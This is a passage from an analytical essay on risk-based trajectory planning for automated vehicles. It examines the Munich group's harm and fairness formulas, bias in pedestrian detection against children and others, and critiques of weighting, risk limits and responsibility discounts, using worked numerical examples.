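| Harm if both people had a vehicle's protection | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| Harm with the cyclist unprotected | 0.50 | 0.008 |

The third row shows the effect of mass alone. Even with a car body around them, the cyclist would suffer about eighteen times the passenger's harm, because the car is fifteen times as heavy as the bicycle. If the two vehicles weighed the same, each person's speed would change by 25 km/h and each would suffer a harm of 0.04. The lack of protection then more than triples the cyclist's harm. In a collision with a lorry ten times as heavy as the car, the car passenger is the more vulnerable person, and their speed changes by ten elevenths of the relative speed.

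Most of the passenger's 0.008 comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which never reaches zero. With these coefficients, it gives a harm of 0.007 even when the speed does not change. Geisslinger acknowledges the inaccuracy but expects it not to matter, since two objects at a standstill do not collide. However, a heavy car's speed barely changes when it hits a cyclist, so the error inflates the passenger's estimated harm in the collisions where the passenger is safest. A designer could remove the error by subtracting the curve's value at zero speed change.

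The formulas also omit the shape of the car's front, so they give the same result for a low saloon and a tall pickup of the same mass. They treat a clipped handlebar as a full impact, which probably overstates the force of the blow but leaves out the harm if the cyclist falls in front of the next vehicle.

### One figure for the whole trajectory

Harm and collision probability both vary along a trajectory, and the planner needs a single number for each person. The Munich group takes the highest value of the product:

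R = maximum over time of (p × H)

The figures below, again invented, are for the cyclist on the close line.

| Time ahead | Collision probability per 100,000 passes | Harm | Product per 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 s | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 s | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The cyclist's risk for this trajectory is the highest of the three products, 2.0 per 100,000 passes. Adding the products would give 3.5, but that would partly count the same swerve three times, because a cyclist who is too far left after one second will probably still be too far left half a second later. Taking the highest value avoids this double counting but ignores duration. If the peaks are equal, a car that stays beside a cyclist for two seconds gets the same figure as one that passes in half a second, although the longer pass gives the cyclist more time to swerve into the car.

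Each figure covers only a collision with the automated car. If the car's manoeuvre makes the cyclist brake and a van behind hits them, the cyclist's figure does not include that collision.

### What the harm model leaves out on purpose

The Munich model excludes age, sex, quality of life and damage to property. Geisslinger gives ethical and practical reasons for limiting the inputs to physical facts. The law restricts weighting by personal characteristics, and a planner cannot determine how many people are in another car or where they sit.

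Geisslinger's group made a similar choice about car occupants. In the US records, a crash into the driver's side appears more harmful than the same crash into the other side, because the driver's seat is rarely empty. The group accepted slightly lower predictive accuracy and made the curve symmetrical so that a front passenger would not count for less than a driver.

Leaving out age reduces accuracy more, because the same blow is more likely to seriously injure an old person than a young adult. The two pedestrians in the earlier example, aged eighty and thirty, had harms of 0.8 and 0.4. A model that ignores age might use 0.6 for both, which understates the older person's harm by a quarter and overstates the younger one's by half. In everyday driving, the vehicle would therefore give the older pedestrian less room than an accurate estimate would justify, so the omission itself disadvantages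 older people.

Including age would correct this, but the vehicle would then steer towards the younger person in an emergency. It would also depend on software estimating ages from camera images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled thousands of pedestrians in street images only as "child" or "adult", because people can't reliably judge age more finely from such pictures. Software that misclassified a frail sixty-year-old as fit would give that person less room than if it had not tried to classify them.

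A designer could instead give every pedestrian the harm figure of a frail one, 0.8 in this example. The planner would then need no information about age. The older person's figure would be right, and the younger person would get more room than necessary. This would cause some delay, and it would shift risk towards car occupants unless the designer treated them as frail too. It still seems better than using an average, at least in ordinary driving, where the delay is usually a few seconds.

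Much the same reasoning applies to sex. If women are more likely than men to be injured in a particular kind of crash, a single curve fitted to both sexes understates the harm to women. Using the women's curve for everyone avoids having to guess anyone's sex.

### Risk from the other road user's side

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this overlooks the fact that people on the road don't know what the car is about to do. If it overtakes through a driver's blind spot and cuts in, the car may calculate a low risk even though the driver has had no chance to prepare. That criticism is sound, but their other one, that the Munich method ignores differences in severity, seems mistaken, because the speed-change formula gives the cyclist in the example fifteen times the passenger's change in speed.

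Their planner therefore calculates each possible collision twice. One calculation uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user and the severity for the car. The other uses the road user's presumed uncertainty about the car and the severity for that road user. From these they define three costs:

- The egoistic cost adds up the risks from the car's side.
- The altruistic cost adds up the risks from the other road users' side.
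- The collective cost is the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

Unlike the Munich method, all three add up risk over the predicted moments, so a long exposure counts for more than a short one.

Of the 683 simulated scenarios, 547 were at a T-junction, 71 involved merging lanes and 65 were on a US highway. The researchers ran each one seven times: once with the egoistic cost, and three times with each of the other two costs, assuming that road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about the car. The collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% to cut the risk to others by 8.4 to 22.3%. It made almost as much progress as the egoistic planner. At the T-junction, it travelled 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average, about 1% less than the egoistic planner's 52.3.

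The altruistic planner greatly increased the car's own risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. At least in these simulations, then, ignoring the passengers was not a reliable way to protect everyone else. The altruistic planner also covered only 46.4 to 51.2 metres at the T-junction.

Assumptions about what others know could change a manoeuvre completely. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were assumed to have a good idea of its movements. When they were assumed to be less certain, it slowed down and joined behind the second car, where the gap was larger.

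However, the researchers set these levels by hand and gave every road user in a scenario the same uncertainty about the car. The simulations treated a driver looking straight at the car the same as one who had it in their blind spot, so they did not test the case that best supports the argument.

In real traffic, a surprised driver may brake or swerve dangerously, but the simulated road users did not react, so surprise could not cause a collision in the simulation. The scenarios involve turning, merging and highway driving, so they also provide little evidence about cyclists or pedestrians.

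### Children are harder to detect

The Munich planner and the one built by Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate risk only for road users that the car has detected, and detection software misses some groups of people more often than others. Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They counted a person as detected if the software's box overlapped the correct one by more than half. On average, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points.

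All the labelled people were at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these were not especially difficult cases. Going by the published percentages, only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. To check whether this imbalance explained the gap, the researchers repeated the test with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap hardly changed.

Even the more accurate detectors missed children more often than adults. By day, a detector called Faster RCNN missed 4.5% of adults and 25% of children, more than five times the adult rate. ALFNet, a less accurate detector, missed 26.5% of adults and 49% of children, less than twice the adult rate. A firm that chose its detector by overall accuracy would protect both groups better, but could still leave children several times as likely as adults to be missed.

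Size probably explains much of this. Children fill fewer pixels than adults, and the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. A child 1.13 metres tall at 30 metres looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 45 metres. If a detector needs a person to appear at least that tall, a car doing 70 km/h will detect the adult 45 metres away and the child only 30 metres away. The car needs about 37 metres to stop with a half-second reaction time and hard braking, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child.

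### Skin tone, darkness and rain

The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised the finding and added that the bias grew significantly in poor light. In the revised version, the overall gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

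Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had produced nearly all of the original gap. Both had missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, which is odd for two different programs. In the revision, both miss slightly fewer dark-skinned people than light-skinned ones. YOLOX's miss rate for men by day fell from 22.7% to 9.7%, while ALFNet's barely changed. This suggests that the researchers had made a mistake in how they first ran or scored YOLOX and RetinaNet.

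The revised result does not rule out a difference by skin tone. Only one of the four datasets had skin-tone labels, and the night-time percentages imply a sample of about 119 dark-skinned people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Singer's warning about biased detection may still be right for some systems, but the evidence of a gap for children is much stronger.

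The detectors' average miss rate rose from 19% by day to 38% at night for adults, and from 41% to 63% for children, although the night images included only about 71 children. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed women more often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

In rain, the average gap in miss rates between children and adults was 21.6 points, almost the same as in dry weather. The gap was no longer statistically significant for three detectors, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. But every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, so the sample was probably about 20 children. With so few, a large gap can easily fail a significance test.

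### Pose and mobility aids

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a much larger sample, of 194,909 pedestrians in 34,720 images from 31 European cities, to test whether body position affected the performance of eight detectors. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight elbows. Someone crossing in front of a car appears side-on, so detection is weaker for one of the groups most at risk from the car. Hiding the lower body also reduced detection more than hiding the head, which makes people stepping out from behind a parked car harder to detect.

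The detectors missed many more people when the software required higher confidence before counting a detection. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector, missed 1.2% of people when every detection counted and 10.8% when only detections with at least 75% confidence counted. For ALFNet, the figures were 7.2% and 60.6%. An engineer who raises the confidence threshold to prevent needless braking may therefore remove many real people from the risk calculation.

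Wheelchair users are largely missing from this research. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people with mobility aids, widely used driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid. Tests on those datasets therefore cannot produce a miss rate for wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 17,000 images that labels wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames separately, but the images come from indoor settings such as hospitals. Another dataset has 5,819 images and includes mobility scooters. A firm could not use either dataset to measure how well its cars detect a wheelchair user crossing a wet road at dusk, so it would have to collect and label its own street images.

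All these tests used research detectors on single images. A car gets many images a second, and may also have radar and laser scanners, so it will eventually detect most of the people a detector misses in a single image. But a person missed in one image is more likely to be missed in the next, since a distant child is still small a tenth of a second later. The percentages are best used to compare groups, and do not show how many people a commercial car overlooks.

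Some experimental systems use models that interpret images and language together, and these models can also treat people unequally. *AutoTrust* (2024) reports that general-purpose models answered questions about traffic scenes less accurately when the pedestrian was not white, while results for models built for driving varied. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines whether language models copy the racial and gender biases of human drivers when deciding whether to let someone cross. Better detection would not fix such a bias, because the model already has the pedestrian in its input.

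### Errors in predicting movement

After detecting someone, the car has to predict where they will go. According to *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), many models apply one average pattern of behaviour to everybody, although people move differently depending on age, personality and awareness of traffic. One model in that review represents a childlike pedestrian as someone who ignores the car. A planner using an average model would predict that a child will wait at the kerb as an adult would, and would underestimate the probability of the child running out.

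The usual accuracy measures can hide such failures. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) compares two versions of the same network, one trained with a safety-based penalty. The penalty reduced the average error in final position by about 9%, from 0.55 to 0.50 metres, and the number of forecasts that missed by more than a metre by 20%, from 7,521 to 6,033. The whole gap in the overtaking example is one metre, so these large misses matter far more to the person than the average error does. A designer should count them separately for children, slow walkers and wheelchair users, because the average over all pedestrians could improve while one group's forecasts got worse.

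Giving the network a person's age or sex does not reliably improve its forecasts. In *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023), these traits gave the best results of any single type of information on one dataset, but on another, adding gender made the forecasts worse than using no such information. Leaving the traits out does not guarantee equal treatment. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) that a network trained on human movement can pick up gender from patterns in the data even if nobody supplies it. The harm formula has few inputs and anyone can read them, but a designer who excludes personal traits from it still has to test the forecasts.

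### A missed person has a risk of zero

The Munich formulas account for uncertainty about where a detected person will go, but not for the possibility that the car has failed to detect someone. The car makes no forecast and calculates no collision probability for an undetected person, which has the same effect as setting that person's risk to zero.

In the country road example, the close line had a total risk of 2.9 per 100,000 passes and the wide line 3.2. If the car fails to detect the cyclist, the calculated totals fall to 0.9 and 2.7 because they include only the passenger and the lorry driver, and the close line appears three times as safe as the wide one. In practice the car might not move out at all, because its planner has no data showing anyone to overtake. If it then hit the cyclist, its records would show an unusually low estimated risk up to the collision.

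The same error distorts a firm's statistics. If a car's cameras missed 41% of children and 19% of adults, as the research detectors did by day, the recorded risks would add up to at most 59% of the children's total and 81% of the adults'. The true shares would be lower, because a car does not steer away from people it has not detected. A report based on these records would make children look safer than they are, even if the planner treated the people it detected fairly.

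Many detectors produce weak detections that the software then discards, so the planner ignores people who may be there. An easy partial fix is to multiply the risk to each person by the detector's confidence that the person is there. Suppose a detector is 40% confident that it has found a child who, if there, faces a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5, for a risk of 0.0005. If the software discards detections below 50% confidence, the planner treats the risk as zero. Multiplying by the confidence gives 0.0002, which might be enough to make the car slow down and check again. This works only if detections with 40% confidence are correct 40% of the time, which the designer has to check separately for children and adults.

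Multiplying by detection confidence does not account for a person the car has not detected, such as a child hidden behind a van. The planner also needs to estimate the risk from the hidden space itself, based on how often people step out of such places. Near a school at half past three, that estimate should be high enough to slow the car even when the street looks empty.

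## Sharing risk by a weighted formula

A planner that has estimated each person's risk still needs a rule for comparing trajectories that endanger different people. The simplest rule is to add up the risks and pick the trajectory with the lowest total. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, shares Goodall's concern that the total can fall while vulnerable road users end up worse off. The Munich researchers from the previous section tried to prevent this by adding fairness measures to the total, each with its own weight.

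### Why the lowest total may not be fair

In *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey argues for fairness using the example of an automated car on a cliff road. The car meets a bus that has crossed into its lane, carrying a driver and 30 passengers. If the car carries on, the bus driver will swerve back, with about a 90% chance of losing control and going over the edge. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its single occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A car programmed to put its occupant first would carry on. If many cars were programmed this way, they would shift the remaining danger of driving onto people in ordinary vehicles.

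Berkey expects automated vehicles to be expensive at first, so these people would also tend to be poorer. If automated vehicles had 70% fewer accidents than other vehicles, but collisions between the two kinds killed people in the ordinary vehicles five times as often, total deaths might fall. Berkey would still object to this pattern if different programming could have shared the risk more evenly without causing more deaths. Berkey accepts that the argument also counts against large SUVs, which already protect the people inside and endanger those outside.

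When the two aims conflict, Berkey generally puts reducing harm ahead of equality. This avoids "levelling down", making some people worse off only so that they are no better off than others. Berkey expects few conflicts because nobody knows in advance whether they will be in the car or the bus, so a rule that minimises total harm tends to even out everyone's risk over time. That is plausible for people who all travel in vehicles, but much less so for someone who cycles everywhere and so always has the cyclist's share of the risk.

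Berkey argues separately, and more tentatively, that vehicle occupants should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because occupants create serious danger for their own benefit while pedestrians and cyclists expose others to little or none. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. This argument does not depend on who can afford an automated vehicle, so it is the better one for judging how a car passes a cyclist.

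Berkey's conclusion about firms is weaker than the argument for it. Berkey concludes that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell vehicles that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one firm does so, the others are probably permitted to follow. This duty gives cyclists little protection, because it lapses when a single competitor ignores it. That is a good reason for a rule that binds all firms, like the EU's ban on giving people outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside.

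### Four levels and a risk limit

The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues first sorts its candidate trajectories into four validity levels, from best to worst:

1. The trajectory is valid.
2. It exceeds the maximum acceptable risk for somebody.
3. It runs into something on the predicted paths.
4. The car cannot physically follow it, for example because the turn is too sharp.

The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any trajectories. If some are valid, it scores each by adding its penalties for risk, discomfort and poor mobility, where mobility means getting to the destination quickly. If none is valid, it minimises the risk penalty alone. Travel time therefore counts when even one option is just under the limit, but not when every option is slightly over it.

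The limit affects whole manoeuvres. Geisslinger demonstrates this with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because its cost function penalises driving below the target speed, so the slower it goes, the more risk it accepts to get past. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, the same planner with the same weights stays behind the scooter, although it has no rule about scooters or safe gaps. This result depends on planning two seconds ahead. If the car plans only one second ahead, it can start to overtake before it can calculate how dangerous that is.

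Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Speed limits and minimum distances already imply a judgement about this, and Geisslinger and three colleagues tried to make that judgement explicit in *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023). They compare automated vehicles with other kinds of transport and weigh risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

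A risk limit for one trajectory is also hard to interpret unless the designer knows how often cars will come close to the limit. On the Munich harm scale, a fleet that passed a million cyclists a day, each time at a limit of exactly 10 per million, would seriously injure an average of ten of them daily.

### The four terms in the risk cost

The cost of risk combines four terms. R₁ to Rₙ are the risks to the n road users, and each w is a weight.

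**Total risk.** The planner averages everyone's risk:

J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. It is the utilitarian part of the formula, in which smaller risks to several people can outweigh a larger risk to one. They divide by n so that the term stays in the same range on a quiet road and a busy one. However, the penalty for delay does not shrink in the same way. If the car detects seven more pedestrians, all in no danger, in a scene that had three people, the danger to a cyclist counts for less than a third as much against the passenger's time. A designer could avoid this by leaving out people whose risk is the same on every trajectory.

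**Equality.** The planner takes the difference in risk between each pair of people and averages the differences:

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

This term is meant to keep the planner from concentrating risk on one person to lower the total. If the planner used only this term, it would choose certain death for two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them, because the two would then face equal risk.

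In practice, the planner compares the risks of individual collisions. It calculates the risk to the car's occupants from everyone around them, but for everyone else it calculates only the risk of a collision with the car. If it compared each person's total calculated risk, the car's occupants would nearly always appear worst off.

**Worst harm.** The planner finds the most severe injury that the trajectory could cause, however unlikely, and raises it to a power γ:

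J_M = (largest H)^γ

The group derives this term from the maximin rule in John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off. The term is meant to distinguish a likely bruise from an unlikely death when both have the same risk figure. A vehicle using only this term would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 to each, although the second option has a lower total risk.

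**Responsibility.** The planner subtracts part of the risk to anyone who is responsible for the danger:

J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ

Here r is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always stays below 1. The full formula is:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

The division by n in the last term matters a great deal, but the group's 2022 preprint leaves it out. Without it, with three road users and an r of 0.5, the total-risk term would add a rule-breaker's risk with a factor of 1/3 and the responsibility term would subtract it with a factor of 1/2. On those two terms alone, the planner would gain by endangering that person. Geisslinger's thesis includes the division, so a rule-breaker's risk always has some weight.

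### Overtaking a cyclist

To keep the arithmetic readable, the following figures are invented and much higher than a real car should accept. An automated car with one occupant is behind a cyclist while another car approaches. The automated car can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide, nearer the oncoming car, or wait. Each person has a single risk figure, and nobody is breaking a rule.

| | Close pass | Wide pass | Waiting |
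|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk, per million | 1 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Cyclist's risk, per million | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Oncoming driver's risk, per million | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Total, per million | 13 | 13.8 | 2 |
| Total-risk term (the average), per million | 4.33 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Equality term, per million | 8 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Worst harm | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Within a limit of 10 per million? | No | Yes | Yes |

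The close pass has a slightly lower total and a lower worst harm, because a head-on crash would be more severe than hitting the cyclist. The wide pass spreads the risk much more evenly. If worst harm is left out, a small weight on equality is enough to change the result, since the wide pass wins once w_E is more than 1/24 of w_B. The limit of 10 rules out the close pass whatever the weights, because the cyclist's risk would be 12.

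Waiting beats both passes on every measure in the table, so no positive weights on these measures can make the car pass without a weight on time. If the wide pass saves 10 seconds and adds 11.8 per million to the total risk, it causes one serious injury for about every 235 hours saved. The US road appraisal figures described earlier imply that one death is equivalent to 650,000 hours. Even if a serious injury is only a tenth as bad as a death, the wide pass is hundreds of times too dangerous for the time it saves. The fairness terms can improve how the car passes, but setting the weight on time too high is a worse mistake than getting those terms wrong, because it makes the car pass when it should wait.

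TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes a similar encounter with a bicycle and an oncoming truck, and says that in unclear cases the car always waits until the risk to everyone is acceptable. If the limit on acceptable risk is 5 per million, the car has to wait here. At 10 per million, the wide pass is acceptable, and the weight on time determines whether the car waits.

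### How large an equality weight can be

The equality term can also reward added risk that helps no one. Suppose the car takes the wide pass and something raises the cyclist's risk from 3 to 4 per million without helping anyone else. The total-risk term rises by 0.33 per million, but the equality term falls by 0.67 because the cyclist's risk is now closer to that of the other two. If both terms have the same weight, the planner scores this as an improvement.

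This is levelling down. Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount e adds e/n to the average and takes 2e/n off the equality term, so the planner scores the change as an improvement whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2023 paper, which allows this. The thesis avoids it with weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. A designer who agrees with Berkey that equality should not increase harm needs to keep w_E well below half of w_B. Even then, the planner may accept a higher total risk in exchange for a more even split, as it does with the wide pass.

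### Why the worst-harm term needs rescaling

The risks in the example are a few millionths, whereas the worst harms are 0.6 and 0.9. With the thesis's weights and no rescaling, total risk and equality together favour the wide pass by 0.63 per million. The worst-harm term favours the close pass by 0.105, about 168,000 times as much. The planner would in effect ignore probability and choose the trajectory whose worst possible crash was least harmful.

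A designer could divide the worst harm by a constant, but the choice of constant can then change how the car passes, even when the stated weight on worst harm stays at 0.35. Dividing by 100,000 gives the close pass a score of 5.4 per million and the wide pass 5.8, so without a limit the car picks the lower score and passes close. Dividing by a million gives the close pass 3.5 and the wide pass 2.9, so the car passes wide.

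The Munich planner uses the exponent γ instead. According to Geisslinger, the group found its value by experiment, so that the term's average falls in a similar range to the others. The thesis presents the formula without a value for γ. The front page of the public code repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, does not list the value either, so an auditor has to look for it in the source files.

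An exponent is a poor way to change units, because it shrinks small harms far more than large ones. In the example, an exponent of 24 turns the close pass's 0.6 into 4.7 per million, which is comparable with the other terms, but turns the wide pass's 0.9 into about 80,000 per million. An exponent of about 117 would bring the 0.9 down to a few millionths, but the 0.6 would then practically vanish, so no single exponent suits both crashes. A high exponent also makes the planner respond strongly to the difference between harms of 0.9 and 0.95, and hardly at all to the difference between 0.3 and 0.6. This is a value judgement that nobody would find by reading the weights.

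The term also needs a probability cut-off. A bell curve never reaches zero, so nearly every trajectory has some chance of a fatal collision. A designer has to decide how improbable a crash must be before the planner leaves it out of the search for the worst harm.

### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated driving problems set in Europe, the United States and China. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not calculate risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

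The 2023 paper used equal weights and showed harm by group only in a chart. It compared the 100 highest risks each group faced under the two planners. For pedestrians and cyclists, these risks were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while those for the car itself were about the same. The results for injuries in simulated collisions were less clear, because harm to everyone outside the car was similar under both planners.

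Geisslinger repeated the test in a thesis, using the weights 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, which came from an online survey of 247 people, most of them young men. Geisslinger also ran the test with each term alone. In the table, a harm of 1 corresponds to one certain serious injury, and the column for other vehicles shows the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total harm |
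|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from calculating risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm and more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit.

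Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one cut the harm to vulnerable road users by a further 56%. Harm to the automated car rose by 0.51, and harm in other vehicles rose by 1.07. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, but other drivers and their passengers, who gained nothing from the automated trip, bore about twice as much of the increase. On Berkey's view that is hard to defend, since some of them will be driving older cars because they cannot afford anything else.

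The formula did less well against the total-risk planner. Adding the equality and worst-harm terms lowered harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. One bad crash can add almost 1 to these figures, so the difference may be chance. The results suggest that the worst-harm term, after rescaling, did not dominate, because the ethical planner behaved much more like the total-risk planner than like the worst-harm one. At these weights, a firm that counted everyone's risk equally would have got nearly the same outcome with a formula that is easier to explain.

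Equality on its own protected vulnerable road users best, but it also illustrates levelling down. Compared with the total-risk planner, it reduced harm to these road users by 0.69 but increased harm to the automated car by 5.42.

#### The effect of the limit

Geisslinger then added the maximum acceptable risk to the ethical planner.

| Limit on risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| 1,000 per million | 14.13 |
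| 100 per million | 13.32 |
| 10 per million | 12.00 |
| 1 per million | 12.73 |

The best limit reduced total harm by 3.21, almost ten times the reduction from replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. A designer who can make only one of these changes should probably choose the limit, although it hardly changed how harm was divided between groups and will not make the shares any fairer.

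The strictest limit did slightly worse than the one before it. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated traffic, which does not brake for a car that slows down or stops, so driving cautiously can cause a crash. Real drivers usually brake, so the best limit on a real road could be much lower than 10 per million.

The scenarios were also unusually dangerous. Many were hand-made near-accidents, and the winning entries in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% and 50% of the problems in its two phases. The totals therefore do not show how often such a car would injure people in normal traffic. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the Munich work does not specify whether the car has to meet any standard of travel efficiency. This matters because the weight on time determines whether the car overtakes at all. Geisslinger set that weight by trial and did not optimise it.

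In most scenarios, an onlooker would hardly notice the difference between the planners. In a few, however, the trajectories that score best on the separate terms are more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. Geisslinger suggests collecting these cases to test how any firm's vehicle resolves conflicts between principles. Such tests would work even if the firm kept its software secret.

### The objection from Kirchmair and Paulo

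The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo published a comment on the planner in the same journal that year, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to a summary by Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

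The planner takes Rawls's principle out of its original context. Rawls asked how a society should arrange its basic institutions if people had to choose them without knowing their own place in it, and argued for giving priority to the group with the worst prospects. The planner applies the idea to the worst possible injury in the next two seconds. In the overtaking example, the person with the worst prospects is the cyclist on the close pass, at 12 per million. But the worst-harm term favours the close pass, because the wide pass carries a small chance of a more severe crash for somebody else. If the term used the highest individual risk instead of the highest possible harm, it would compare 12 with 5.4 and favour the wide pass. That would be closer to what people usually mean by protecting the worst-off.

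Conflict between principles is less damaging by itself, since a cost function is meant to weigh considerations against each other. But none of the theories provides the weights. A utilitarian has no reason to give equality 12%, and Rawls did not propose maximin as one principle among several, to be given 35% of the weight. Kirchmair and Paulo cite a standard medical ethics textbook that has doctors balance four principles, and a book by critics of that method, who complain that a list of principles gives no guidance once the principles conflict. The same complaint applies to the Munich formula, where the weights decide how such conflicts are resolved and therefore need a justification of their own.

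The Munich group does not appear to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger's thesis, submitted a few months later, contains arguments that could serve as one. Geisslinger uses simple cases to show that each principle gives an unacceptable answer when used alone, and notes that the European Commission's expert group recommended combining several. Geisslinger also presents the planner as an engineer's improvement on existing software, open to correction, and not as a complete ethical theory. This is a fair defence of combining principles, but it doesn't justify these particular ones, and the worst-harm term looks hard to keep in its present form.

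Adding weighted terms also rules out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose that lower scores are better, and that one manoeuvre scores 0 on total risk and 10 on inequality, another scores 10 and 0, and a compromise scores 6 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always has a weighted sum of 6, while at least one of the extremes has a sum of 5 or less. The planner will never choose the compromise, although many people would. A planner that compared manoeuvres by their largest weighted term, instead of the sum, could choose it with the same number of weights.

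### Discounting the risk of a child who runs out

The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk to someone who has broken a traffic rule. To identify violations, the planner calculates a "reachable set" for each road user, which is the area that person could physically and legally reach at each moment. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's reachable set, for example because the cyclist would have to run a red light to be there, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for avoiding it. The size of the reduction would depend on how serious the violation is, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values open.

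They give two reasons for the term. People who follow the rules rely on others to do the same, so it seems unfair to make them carry the risk that a rule-breaker creates. Pedestrians might also learn to step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop, and a discount could discourage this.

Neither reason applies well to a child. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars. If the car brakes in its lane, the child's risk is 200 per million and the occupant's is 10. If it also steers onto the verge, the child's risk falls to 50 and the occupant's rises to 120. The totals are 210 and 170, so the car steers. If the child's risk is discounted by half, it counts as 100 or 25, the totals become 110 and 145, and the car stays in its lane. The child's risk is then four times what it would be if the car steered. On total risk alone, any discount above about 27% keeps the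 car in its lane. The equality term still counts the child's risk in full, and at the thesis's weights it would raise that threshold to about 63%, leaving aside worst harm. The child's protection would then depend on the combination of two unrelated settings, the discount and the weight on equality.

A child of six does not choose to take a risk in the way an adult does. German civil law recognises this by not holding children under ten liable for accidents with motor vehicles unless they cause them on purpose. A discount also cannot deter people who don't know about it. Publicising it might deter adults, but firms would then be announcing that their cars take less care around people who step into the road.

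The car could try to exempt children from responsibility, but detectors are poor at recognising them, and adults can have excuses too. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one running from an attacker, but the software cannot detect the difference. The thesis adds the case of a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle outside the automated car's view. The planner might assign that driver responsibility for a sensible reaction.

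A better default is to set the discount to zero for pedestrians and cyclists. This is only slightly less fair to the occupants, who are better protected and chose to travel by car. People could abuse cars that always stop, and that is a reasonable concern, but most such abuse would cause delay, which a city can deal with through crossings, barriers or fines.

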